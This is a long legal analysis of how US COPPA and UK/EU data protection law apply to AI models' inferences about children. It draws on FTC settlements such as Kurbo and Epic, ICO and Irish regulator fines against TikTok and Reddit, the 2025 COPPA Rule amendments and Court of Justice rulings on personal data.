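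The FTC had gone further a year earlier. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. It collected their weight, height, food intake and exercise. Children could sign up by claiming to be a parent or at least 13, and hundreds later changed their date of birth to show they were younger and kept their accounts. The company also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for it to be deleted. In March 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected unlawfully, and destroy any models or algorithms it had developed from that data.

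### What deleting an algorithm means

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means giving up the profits of a wrong, and here the company gives up what its software learned from the data. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 children's food diaries to predict which users will give up on a diet. If it deletes only the diaries, it keeps a working model and most of the benefit of having broken the law. The order requires it to find the unlawful data, identify every model trained on it, and destroy both the data and the models. The FTC does not have to show that anyone could extract a particular child's diary from the model.

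The FTC had already used the remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. In 2023 it required Edmodo, an education platform, to destroy models built with children's data collected without valid consent. The FTC obtained these orders through settlements, and all three companies could continue their main business without the models they had to destroy.

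The Kurbo order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. Read literally, similar wording would require a developer to delete a general-purpose model trained on trillions of words because a few thousand came unlawfully from children. Deleting the files that contain the model's weights would be technically simple, but training a replacement could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and every product that relied on the model would have to switch. If the developer opposed such an order, a court would probably ask why a narrower one would not be enough.

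A narrower order is sometimes possible because developers usually train a general model first and then adjust it with further examples, which may include users' conversations. If the developer used children's chats only at that later stage, it could delete the adjusted version and go back to a copy saved before the chats were added. This would work only if the company had kept that copy and recorded which data went into each version.

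If the data was in the original training set, the options are worse, because nobody can find one child's contribution among the weights and remove it. The developer can repeat the full training run without the data. It can also plan for deletion in advance by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion request affects only one model, but several small models usually perform worse than one large one. Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model until it stops reproducing the unwanted material. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the information may still be in the weights, and a user may be able to recover it with further training or unusual questions.

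The developer would also need to know which examples came from children. A chatbot company can search its logs by account, although children who gave a false date of birth will be hard to find. Pictures scraped from the web don't come with ages. To find the children in them, the developer would have to estimate the age of everyone pictured, and so infer more about children in order to comply.

Deleting a model also does little once its developer has published the weights, because other people's copies remain. Models trained on the deleted model's outputs would remain too, so an order would have to specify whether it covers them.

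Even a complete deletion would not stop models from inferring facts about children. A replacement trained only on lawful data would still learn what a nine-year-old looks like and how to read a school crest. The remedy removes what a company gained from unlawful data, but it doesn't prevent that company or others from training new models with the same skill.

### Defaults that exposed children to strangers

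Epic Games, the maker of the online game *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay a $275 million penalty for breaking COPPA. The FTC alleged that Epic had collected data from players under 13 without parental consent and had made parents go through unreasonable steps to have it deleted. In a separate case, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over designs that led players into unwanted purchases.

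The privacy complaint also charged Epic over *Fortnite*'s settings. The game had live voice and text chat switched on by default, and it matched children and teenagers with strangers. Some players suffered bullying, threats and harassment. Epic's employees had urged the company to change the default, and when it added a way to switch voice chat off, players had trouble finding it. The FTC based this charge on its general power to act against unfair business practices, which has no age limit, so the order could protect teenagers as well as younger children. Epic must keep chat off for both groups unless a parent, or a teenage player, turns it on. It also had to delete data collected from under-13s unless it obtained a parent's consent or the player turned out to be older.

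The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their products and, by default, to use only the data needed for each purpose. The Irish regulator handles many cases against large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2022 it fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. Children aged 13 to 17 could switch to business accounts, which for a time publicly displayed their email address or telephone number. Children's ordinary accounts were also public by default. The regulator also reprimanded Meta and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the law.

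It fined TikTok €345 million a year later for its practices in the second half of 2020. Children's accounts were public by default there too, so anyone could see what they posted, and the sign-up and posting screens nudged them towards the public options. A feature called Family Pairing let an adult link their account to a child's, but TikTok did not check that the adult was the child's parent or guardian. The linked adult could then turn on direct messages for a child aged 16 or over. TikTok had three months to comply. The regulator did not find that TikTok's age checks broke the GDPR, but it did find that the company had not properly considered how public accounts would affect children under 13 who got past those checks.

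In these cases the companies already had children's information, and the regulators objected to the people the product showed it to or allowed to contact the child. A company with fully valid parental consent could still have lost on this point.

### No age checks and no impact assessment

The ICO has concentrated on services that officially ban under-13s but admit them in practice. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 for its conduct between May 2018 and July 2020. TikTok asked users for their date of birth, and children got in by entering a false one. The ICO estimated that TikTok had around 1.75 million UK users under 13 in 2020 (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026). It found that TikTok had processed these children's data without parental consent and had not explained its practices clearly enough.

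TikTok's appeal lasted more than three years but never reached those findings. TikTok argued that it had processed the data for artistic purposes, because users make and watch creative videos, and that the ICO therefore needed a court's permission before fining it. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). It held that the processing itself must have an artistic purpose, and that merely helping to distribute artistic work does not qualify. TikTok was using children's data to choose which videos and advertisements to show them. A chatbot company that called its replies literature would probably lose for the same reason. The Upper Tribunal sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, but TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay.

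In February 2026 the ICO also fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for having no age checks, no lawful ground for using the data of children under 13, and no impact assessment. Later that month it fined Reddit £14,472,500 for much the same failings. In setting Reddit's fine, it considered how many children were affected, how much harm they might have suffered, how long the failings lasted and the company's worldwide turnover, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026).

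Reddit barred children under 13 in its terms but did nothing to check ages until July 2025, apart from asking people whether they were over 18 before showing them adult content. Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision*, by a British law firm, sets out why the company had no lawful ground for using younger children's data:

- **Consent.** Reddit asked users to accept advertising and analytics cookies, but for a child under 13 a parent has to agree, and Reddit made no attempt to involve parents.
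- **Contract.** Reddit argued that it needed the data to provide the service it had promised. The ICO replied that Reddit did not offer its service to under-13s, so they could not have formed a contract with it.
- **Legitimate interests.** The ICO decided that the children's interests outweighed Reddit's.

A minimum age does little to help a company in Britain. A ban on under-13s can help a general service avoid COPPA, but under the UK GDPR, Reddit's ban removed contract as a legal ground it might have relied on to process their data. Reddit committed a separate breach by allowing users aged 13 to 17 for years without assessing the risks to them. It argued that moderators protected its users, but the ICO considered moderation inadequate because harmful posts stay up until someone removes them.

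Reddit appealed in the spring but withdrew the appeal in December 2026, so it must pay the full fine (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). It still disagrees with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). The ICO responded that a company "cannot leave the door wide open to children" and then claim that they were not supposed to come in. Because both Reddit and TikTok gave up their challenges, no tribunal has ruled on the ICO's position that a service without effective age checks has no lawful ground for using young children's data.

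Other regulators are raising the same complaint. In March 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Snapchat that covers its reliance on users to state their own age. In the same month an international network of privacy regulators reported on almost 900 websites and apps used by children, and its reviewers got round the age checks on 72% of them. The ICO asked Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X how they keep young children out. It still considers the self-declared ages that Reddit now collects too easy to fake.

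### Did any case turn on an inference?

Several of these companies drew inferences from children's data, but in every case the regulators punished an earlier or later step in the process, not inferring something new about a child.

| Case | What the company worked out from the data | What the regulator objected to |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | Which advertisements would interest a viewer | Collecting identifiers without parents' consent |
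| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | How children speak | Keeping recordings and transcripts too long |
| TikTok, ICO, 2023 | Which videos and advertisements to show each user | Using under-13s' data without parents' consent, and poor explanations |
| Reddit, 2026 | What to put in each user's feed | No lawful ground for using under-13s' data, and no impact assessment |

The Reddit fine comes closest to a penalty for inference. Reddit's privacy policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Reddit fined nearly $20 million by UK online privacy regulator*, tells users that the company infers attributes such as their age range and gender. The ICO also noted in its findings that Reddit analysed children's activity, including what they did on advertisers' websites, and used their data to choose what they saw. It found that Reddit had no lawful ground for using under-13s' data at all, which would make any inference from that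 data unlawful too, but it did not decide that any particular inference was unlawful. For users aged 13 to 17, whom Reddit was entitled to admit, the ICO faulted only the missing risk assessment and the unclear privacy notice.

The ICO came close to a decision on sensitive information once, in 2022, when it proposed to fine TikTok £27 million. Its provisional findings included the unlawful use of special category data, the legal term for information on matters such as health, ethnicity and religion. A video app could learn such things from what a child watches as well as what they type. After hearing TikTok's objections, the ICO dropped that finding and set the fine at less than half the proposed amount.

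When regulators discussed inferences about age, they mostly wanted companies to make more of them. The Disney order treats age estimation as a safeguard. In the American case, TikTok's US business told the court in its defense that it had developed systems to identify children under 13 who had lied about their age. The ICO fined Imgur and Reddit partly for knowing too little about who their users were. A chatbot company could reasonably conclude that regulators expect it to infer users' ages, but no decision covers what it may do with the other things its model infers in the process.

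All of these cases also involved data from a child using the service or toy, like the girl who uploads her own photograph. None involved a relative sending in a picture, a stranger running a downloadable model, or a crawler copying a school's website. The investigation most likely to test an inference is one the ICO opened in 2025 into how TikTok uses 13- to 17-year-olds' data to recommend videos. TikTok at first appealed against the ICO's demand for information about that processing, according to The News International.

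## Does COPPA cover information that a model infers?

In each of those cases, regulators could act without deciding whether an inference about a child is itself personal information. In the FTC's view, COPPA does not cover what a company infers from information that came from someone other than a child. The FTC has not decided whether COPPA covers inferences from information the child supplied, and no enforcement case has depended on the answer.

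The best evidence of the FTC's position is the COPPA Rule as amended in April 2025 and the accompanying commentary, where the FTC explains its reasons for each change and replies to comments on its 2024 proposal.

### The catch-all

COPPA's definition of personal information lists specific items, and a child's age, school and illnesses are not among them. They count only under the catch-all at the end, which covers facts "concerning the child" or the parents that the operator "collects online from the child" and combines with a listed identifier. The catch-all is paragraph 11 in the current eCFR text, but the commentary still uses its old number, 10, from before the FTC inserted biometric identifiers ahead of it.

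Both the COPPA statute and the FTC's rule treat information about a child as personal if a company collects it from the child and combines it with an identifier. In 1999 the FTC gave the example of a child's hobbies or toys. Liking horses doesn't identify anyone, but it becomes personal information once a company stores it with the child's email address. The identifier can also be a customer number in a cookie or a tablet's IP address. A hosted chatbot has one of these for almost every conversation, so the combination requirement is easy to meet. The dispute is over whether a company "collects" an inferred fact "from the child".

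### What each side asked for

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission asked whether the COPPA Rule's definition of personal information should include data "inferred about, but not directly collected from, children". Its 2024 proposal summarises the replies. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy argued that predictions about a child's behaviour are often very sensitive, and wanted the Rule to cover proxies too, such as the language a child speaks at home. Consumer groups said a skilled analyst could work out a child's location from phone data that the Rule did not protect. Trade associations argued that COPPA covers only data collected "from" a child and that an inferred fact doesn't allow anyone to contact the child.

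The FTC agreed with the trade associations that it had no power to cover data from sources other than the child. But it said inferred data could fall within COPPA if a company combined it with other data that met the definition of personal information, because the definition's catch-all would then apply.

The FTC also asked whether the catch-all needed clarifying, and both sides argued their positions again. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, wanted the FTC to state that an inference about a child is information "concerning the child", so that parents could find out what a company had assumed and have it deleted before it embarrassed the child or led to discrimination. A coalition of state attorneys general proposed adding any information that could reasonably be linked to a child's personal information. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies,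 asked the FTC to confirm that the catch-all did not cover inferred data.

An operator may collect a device number without parental consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the number only to run its service, which includes personalising content. The games companies worried that they would lose this exception if inferences counted as personal information. For example, a company whose game recorded a device number and inferred that the player prefers puzzles to races would then need a parent's consent. Epic Games and the Entertainment Software Association suggested new wording to prevent this.

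### What the FTC decided and what it left open

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) left the catch-all as it was and adopted neither side's wording. In its commentary, the FTC accepted that inferred data can be sensitive, but concluded that data derived from "sources other than a child" cannot be personal information under COPPA because the statute regulates collection from a child. On this reading, if a marketing firm inferred from a mother's shopping that she has a nine-year-old with asthma, COPPA would not apply to that inference.

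This reasoning doesn't settle the case of a girl who uploads her own photograph, since she is the source. The FTC did not adopt the general exclusion the industry wanted, but it also did not repeat or withdraw its 2024 remark that inferred data could fall under the catch-all. Both sides have a reasonable argument.

The argument for covering these inferences begins with the breadth of "collection", which includes passive tracking, so the Rule can't be limited to facts that children knowingly provide. The FTC also accepts that information a company computes can be personal information. If an operator converts a child's photograph into a facial template, a set of measurements used to recognise a face, the template is personal information. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry body, told the FTC during the 2019 review that the Rule already covered using personal information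 to draw inferences about a specific user.

The argument against covering inferences is that "collect" and "derive" mean different things. The girl supplied a picture with an inhaler in it, and the company concluded that she has asthma. In a 2019 question, the FTC contrasted inferred data with data collected from children. Legislators who want to cover inferences can say so, as California's did in its consumer privacy law. The facial template is a special case, because the statute lets the FTC add identifiers that permit someone to contact a specific person. An illness or an age doesn't permit that, so the FTC couldn't add it to the list in the same way.

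The first reading is more persuasive when the company saves the inference in the child's account. The conclusion "has asthma", drawn only from her upload, is then stored with her identifier, just as it would be if she had typed it. It would be odd if her parents could have the typed version deleted but not the inferred one. The reading is much weaker when the model uses the inference only to adjust the wording of one answer, because the company has not recorded it or combined it with an identifier.

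If a saved inference counts as personal information under COPPA, parents can see it, have it deleted and stop the company from using it further. The company must also keep it secure and may not keep it indefinitely. Otherwise, the company has these duties for the photograph but not for the inference it drew from the photograph.

### Drawing an inference as a use of the child's data

COPPA limits some inferences whether or not it covers the inferred information itself. An operator needs a parent's consent to use a child's information as well as to collect it, and inferring a child's health from her photograph is a use of the photograph. Since 2025, the notice sent to parents must explain how the operator intends to use the information it collects. If a homework service tells parents that it uses photographs to answer questions and then also builds health profiles from them, it does not have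 consent for the health profiling.

A company can describe its uses of children's data broadly. Children's advocates wanted companies to match every type of data to a stated purpose, but the FTC declined to require this because the notices might become too complicated. A parent who agrees to "personalisation" may therefore have agreed to many inferences without knowing what they are.

The Rule is stricter when a company relies on an exception to parental consent:

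- **Device numbers and similar identifiers.** A company that collects these without consent may not use them "to amass a profile on a specific individual".
- **Voice recordings.** A company that answers a child's spoken request without consent may not use the recording for any other purpose. Estimating the child's age or mood from it would seem to be another purpose.

These are the closest COPPA comes to a direct limit on inference. They fall away once a parent consents.

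COPPA's ban on requiring a child to disclose more information than an activity needs is less useful against inference, although the FTC treats it as absolute even if a parent agrees. A model can infer a child's age from the message it needs to answer anyway, so the company doesn't have to ask for anything more.

### Faces, voices and avatars

The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise a person automatically or semi-automatically, such as fingerprints, genetic data, voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. Industry groups wanted the Rule to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because that would let companies collect sensitive data and keep it for later. It was also concerned about less obvious identifiers, citing research in which 100 seconds of head and hand movements identified one virtual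 reality user out of more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy.

The FTC's original proposal also included "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Companies objected that this might cover the transcript of a child talking to a toy, or a reading app's assessment of how well a child pronounces words. The FTC dropped the phrase because it could include data that doesn't identify anyone.

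The wording on derived data that the FTC dropped would probably have done little to limit inference. It listed such data as an example of a biometric identifier, so the data would still have had to be usable for recognising someone, and an estimate that a girl is about nine fits millions of children. The FTC said it had only meant to cover things like facial templates. Some consumer groups had asked it to cover all information derived from biometric data, which would have included an age estimated from a face or a voice.

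Multimodal models convert a photograph into numbers before they answer questions about it, and it is still unclear whether COPPA covers those numbers. If an operator kept numbers that could be used to recognise the same child in another picture, they might be a biometric identifier even if the operator never used them that way. Deleting them quickly might not exempt the operator, because the FTC rejected an exception for biometric data that companies promptly delete. However, the FTC's commentary doesn't discuss a model's internal representations.

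The FTC also asked whether a game avatar made from a child's image should count as personal information even if the company never received the photograph. The state attorneys general thought it should, because someone might be able to identify the child from it. Yoti, an age-checking company, noted that an avatar could reveal a child's age, ethnicity or disability. Most commenters were opposed, and the FTC left avatars off its list of personal information. It lacked evidence that avatars identify people, and a company without the original picture would struggle to tell whether an avatar showed a real child, especially now that anyone can generate a realistic one with AI.

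An avatar can still be personal information under the catch-all if the operator collects it online from the child and combines it with an identifier. This slightly helps the argument for covering inferences, since avatars and inferences are both made from the child's data. But the avatar comes from the child, whereas a company usually draws an inference itself after receiving the data.

### Children's data as training material

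An operator now needs separate parental consent before it shares a child's personal information with third parties, including for AI training. Disclosures integral to the service are exempt, but the commentary says that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is never integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a homework app but refuse to let the company share the child's messages with a model developer for training, and the app can't exclude the child because of that refusal.

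The parent must consent to the disclosure through a separate, deliberate action. The company may ask for this consent when the child signs up or later tries a feature that involves sharing data. Consent is not valid if the screen asking for it misleads or pressures the parent.

The app in this example may still have to send each question to the developer to get an answer, and doing so is integral to the service. If the developer also keeps the questions to improve its model, it is using them for its own purposes, and the app needs the separate consent. An app might try to avoid the consent requirement by removing names first, since the Rule defines disclosure as releasing information "in identifiable form". That defence is weaker now that models can identify people from anonymised text, as Lermen and colleagues showed with adults.

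The separate consent requirement doesn't apply to a company that trains its own model on the data it collected, because the company isn't disclosing the data to a third party. It must tell parents about the training and get their general consent, but it doesn't have to let them refuse the training while agreeing to other uses. If a parent later objects to further use of the data, the company may end the child's access, provided it isn't demanding more information than the activity needs. The largest developers run their own chatbots, so the requirement applies mainly to smaller companies that buy access to someone else's model.

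### Keeping data and keeping a model

The amended Rule bans indefinite retention and requires an operator to publish a written policy that states why it collects children's information, why it needs to keep it, and when it will delete it. Companies asked for exceptions to the ban, for example to preserve game scores or serve customers with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused them all, but it allows a company to keep data for a fixed time after a child stops using the service.

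The FTC's proposal would have barred companies from keeping data "for a secondary purpose", but the agency removed that phrase after industry groups complained that it was unclear. An operator can therefore list product improvement among its purposes for keeping data, as long as it sets a deadline for deleting it.

When the deadline passes, the company must delete the messages and photographs, but it is less clear whether it must do anything about a model it has trained on them. Under the Rule, deleting information means ensuring that the company does not keep it in retrievable form and cannot retrieve it "in the normal course of business". Nobody can normally look up one girl's photograph in a model's weights, so the company could argue that the weights don't contain it in retrievable form. That argument would fail for a passage that the model repeats word for word. The retention rule alone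 doesn't require a company to destroy a model, so the FTC has had to obtain that remedy through settlements such as the one over Kurbo.

A chatbot's memory of a particular child is a simpler problem because the notes are stored as text in the child's account, where the company can find and delete them. If the catch-all covers inferred facts, every note about the child needs a deletion deadline. Otherwise, the deadline may apply only to notes of what the child told the chatbot.

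### The four cases under COPPA

The table applies the Rule to the photograph of the nine-year-old at her school gate. It splits the first case in two because the result depends heavily on the kind of chatbot she uses.

| Case | Does COPPA apply to the photograph? | Does it apply to what the model infers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. The girl uploads it to a chatbot meant for under-13s | Yes, and a parent must consent first | Yes as a use of the photograph; unsettled for the inferred fact itself | The information came from a child |
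| 1b. She uploads it to a general chatbot | Only if the company actually knows she is under 13 | Only on the same condition | A general service has no duties without actual knowledge |
| 2. An adult uploads it to a general chatbot | No | No | The information came from a source other than a child |
| 3. Someone analyses it with a downloadable model | No | No | The developer receives nothing, and nobody collects anything online from the girl |
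| 4. A developer scrapes it for training | Probably not | No | The crawler copied it from a website, not from a child |

The FTC did not discuss an adult's photograph of a child in its amendments. The answer for the second case is based on the FTC's statement about inferred data and its similar remark about age checks. Both depend on who supplied the information, so the same reasoning should apply to a photograph that an uncle uploads.

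The result changes if the uncle uses a chatbot designed mainly for young children. The operator of such a service must treat every visitor as a child and would have no way of knowing that he is an adult, so it would need parental consent for his upload too.

A classmate might also upload the girl's picture to a children's chatbot. COPPA applies to the photograph, because it contains a child's image and came from a child. The catch-all covers information about the child who supplied it and that child's parents, so the conclusion that the girl in the picture has asthma would fall outside it even on the broader reading. Consent would also come from the classmate's parents, and the girl's parents might never learn of the upload.

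FTC guidance creates another gap. According to industry comments quoted in the commentary, operators can avoid collecting personal information under the guidance by blurring children's faces before posting their photographs. That made sense when the main risk was that someone would recognise the child, but a model may still infer a girl's school from the crest on her sweatshirt.

In the third case, the model runs on the user's own device. The Entertainment Software Association told the FTC that processing a child's photograph on the child's own device does not trigger COPPA, since the company collects nothing online. The FTC recorded this view without endorsing or rejecting it. If the view is right, a children's app could analyse a child's face or voice on a tablet without a parent's consent.

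The legal position would change if the app guessed a child's age on the tablet and uploaded only the guess and a device number. The company would then have received an inferred fact online from the child's device. That would fit the catch-all better than an inference drawn on the company's servers, even though the company would know much less about the child than if it had received the recording.

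In 2024 the FTC proposed a change that might have helped COPPA cover training data. It would have removed the word "directly" from the provision on collecting data from users of another, child-directed site, so that the Rule also reached companies that knowingly receive children's data secondhand. Most commenters on the proposal objected, and the FTC withdrew it. One reason was that a company with no relationship to a child or its parents would struggle to notify them or ask for consent. A developer that has scraped millions of web pages would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

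### Could COPPA reach further than the FTC thinks?

The best argument for a wider reading relies on the word "about". In the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022), the title of the central section refers to personal information "from and about children", and an operator is someone who collects or maintains personal information "from or about" users. The definition of personal information begins with information "about an individual collected online", and only the catch-all requires it to come from the child. On this argument, the uncle's photograph is personal information because it contains a child's image and the company collected it online, so the FTC was wrong to suggest that the source of information decides whether it is personal information.

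This is a convincing interpretation of the definition, but the definition doesn't impose any duties. The Rule's central prohibition makes it unlawful for an operator "to collect personal information from a child" in a way that breaks the Rule. The uncle's photograph of the girl may be personal information, but the company didn't collect it from a child. A section's title can't extend the prohibition in its text. The phrase "from or about" users helps define who is an operator, and the girl isn't a user of the chatbot.

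COPPA's purpose doesn't give much support for covering inferences either. The Federal Trade Commission's online guidance describes the law's primary goal as giving parents control over what companies collect "from their young children online". The law is designed for cases where a child uses a service and the company can ask a parent for consent. Neither condition is met when a relative shares a picture or a crawler copies a school's website.

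The wider reading is therefore unlikely to bring the second, third or fourth case under COPPA. It is more likely to cover the first, where the photograph came from a child and the only dispute is about the status of the inferred fact. Courts would not have to accept the FTC's view on this, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret unclear statutes for themselves. That could help a parent's argument or a company's.

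Congress could settle whether COPPA covers information that a model infers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026) compares two bills that would rewrite the statute's definition of personal information. Among other changes, they would add persistent identifiers, which now appear only in the FTC's Rule. But a longer list of identifiers would not extend COPPA to the uncle's photograph unless Congress also changed the prohibition so that it no longer depends on collecting information from a child.

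## Do UK and EU data protection rules cover an inference about a child?

UK and EU data protection rules cover most inferences that a hosted model makes about a child, including inferences from a photograph supplied by an adult, which COPPA does not cover. Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data, regardless of who supplied it or whether anyone did. A model's estimate of a girl's age from a picture is therefore personal data if it relates to her and somebody could reasonably identify her.

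The GDPR's definition of profiling also closely fits this kind of inference. It covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as health, behaviour or whereabouts. A company doesn't have to build up a file over time to be profiling someone, so a single inference from one photograph can be enough.

The Court of Justice of the EU, the final authority on EU law, has ruled several times since 2017 on how these definitions apply to inferences.

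### Opinions about a person

Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had repeatedly failed an exam, asked the professional body that set it for a copy of his script. The body refused, arguing that the script was not his personal data, and the Irish regulator agreed. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. According to the court's press release, the words "any information" include opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, as long as they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

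An examiner's comment is an inference about what the candidate knows, drawn from an answer. A model that infers from an inhaler that a girl has asthma is doing much the same, and its conclusion relates to her by its content. A vaguer statement could relate to her by its effect. If a model described the families at her school as mostly poor and a charity relied on that to decide whether to help her, the description would arguably become information about her.

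However, in an earlier ruling in 2014, the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration official's file was not personal data, though the facts it contained about the applicant were. A chatbot company might use that ruling to withhold the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. That argument would probably fail wherever the reasoning contains statements about the girl, such as that she looks small for a ten-year-old.

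### Sensitive facts that somebody could deduce

Special category data, such as facts about health or sexual orientation, has stronger protection, and a controller may process it only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission had to publish declarations of interests from people who ran publicly funded bodies, including the name of a spouse or partner. None of the declarations mentioned sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name. The Court ruled that publishing such names counted as processing special category data.

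Later rulings broadened this. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicines are for the customer is enough. The inhaler in the rucksack is similar, since it might belong to the girl's brother.

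Taken literally, these rulings would turn many ordinary pictures into health or religious data, since people wear glasses, headscarves and plaster casts. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, however, photographs are not automatically special category data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a similar view of video footage. In its example, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not special category data in itself, but becomes so if the operator analyses it to deduce something about the person's health. On this approach, a company that merely stores the school-gate photograph is not processing health data, but it starts to do so when its model generates an answer for a user saying that the girl probably has asthma.

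The law is less clear in the UK. *Nowak* predates the end of the Brexit transition period and remains part of UK law unless a senior court departs from it. UK courts may take *OT* into account, but they don't have to follow it because it came after the transition period. The ICO's guidance gives more weight to how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it on purpose. Under that guidance, an educated guess is ordinary data unless someone acts on it. A passing remark about asthma in a chat could therefore be health data in the EU but not in the UK.

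### Whether the company can tell who the child is

A chatbot company's best argument that the rules don't apply is about identifiability, the other half of the definition. The company may have a photograph of a girl without knowing her name.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not reverse the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, said the Board should have told the shareholders and creditors about the transfer.

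The judges agreed with the Supervisor that the comments related to the people who wrote them. According to the Belgian law firm De Bandt, they reasoned that an opinion is "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds it, so nobody needs to examine its content, purpose or effect. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model's output, which doesn't express a person's thinking, so an inference about a child still has to pass the *Nowak* test of content, purpose or effect.

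The Court rejected the Supervisor's view that coded data are always personal data for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the Board held the key to the code and still had duties. The legal periodical eucrim notes that the Court judged the Board's duty to inform people from the Board's own position when it collected the data, not from Deloitte's. The case then went back to the lower court.

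A chatbot company could argue that, like Deloitte, it cannot identify the person, but its argument is much weaker when it holds a photograph showing a recognisable face, a school crest and a street. Identifiability depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. Lermen and colleagues' experiment with adults showed that models have made those means cheap. A nine-year-old is harder to find by name, but a crest narrows the search to a few hundred pupils. A company can instruct its chatbot never to name strangers, but it still has the means to identify them. The photograph is therefore very likely to be personal data in the company's hands. The company has a stronger argument for a typed message such as "my niece is nine and wheezes at night", which could describe thousands of girls.

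Even then, the answer goes back to an uncle who knows who she is. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court said that data that don't identify anyone to their holder can become personal when the holder passes them to someone who can identify the person. The data are then indirectly personal for the holder too. No court seems to have applied this to a chatbot's answer. If one did, the company would be handling personal data almost every time a relative asked about a child.

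### What the company has to justify

Once an inference is personal data, the company needs a lawful ground for processing it. For the girl in her uncle's picture, most grounds are unavailable because she has no contract with the company and her parents have not consented. The remaining ground is legitimate interests. The company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Under the GDPR, this last condition applies "in particular where the data subject is a child".

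The result of the balancing test will depend on the inference. A chatbot that notices a pupil is in Year 6 and simplifies its explanation is using the inference for her benefit, which would be hard to object to. Saving a guess that her parents are separating, and using it to adjust later recommendations, would probably fail the test. Naming the school of a child in a photograph is the hardest to defend. The company can't tell whether the user is a grandmother sorting old albums or a man who photographed a stranger's daughter, and few children or parents would expect the service to answer either of them.

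The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for a company to justify processing in which its model infers from a conversation that a child is in danger. Safeguarding people under 18 is one of the Act's new recognised legitimate interests, which a company can rely on without a balancing test as long as the processing is necessary.

Processing special category data is harder to justify, because legitimate interests is not among the exceptions. The realistic exception for a chatbot is explicit consent, which a parent, but not an uncle, can give for a young child. Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not a picture posted by a relative or a school. In the EU, a strict reading would forbid the chatbot from telling the uncle that his niece probably has asthma, or from giving a useful answer to a babysitter who mentions a child's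 name and asks what the blue inhaler is for. That result is odd enough that courts may look for a way around it, perhaps by distinguishing a company that seeks health information from one whose users bring it up.

### When the guess is wrong

The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. This matters for any service that stores an estimated age, since models tend to overestimate children's ages. In *Nowak*, the Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate therefore can't use the right to correction to improve his answers afterwards, because his wrong answers accurately record what he knew that day.

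By the same logic, if a girl is nine, a log entry stating that a model guessed "14" is accurate, but an account field that reads "age: 14" and decides which settings she gets is inaccurate. Companies will be tempted to describe everything as a guess, but in 2024 an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded that warning users about possible errors, though helpful, does not by itself satisfy the accuracy requirement.

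The fairness principle also means a company should not use people's data in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect or that harm them without justification. In the study of children's voices by Stewart and colleagues, Gemini confidently gave ages for recordings it had never properly received. A company that used such output to decide what a child may see would have trouble showing that this was fair, whatever lawful ground it relied on.

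Stricter rules apply when an organisation uses an inference to make a significant decision, such as refusing insurance, entirely by machine. The GDPR's explanatory text advises against making such decisions about children. The UK relaxed its version of these rules in 2025 but kept tight limits on decisions that rely on special category data.

### Rights against an answer that nobody stored

The rights to see, correct and erase personal data, and to object to its use, all work for a note saved in the girl's own account, because the company can find the note. Parents usually exercise these rights for young children.

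Suppose instead that her uncle used a temporary chat and the company has since deleted it. The company still processed her data, because the GDPR covers any automated operation on personal data, however brief. In 2023 the Court of Justice treated an app that scanned Covid certificates and displayed their contents as processing personal data. So the company needed a lawful ground when the model produced the answer, and deleting the chat doesn't change that.

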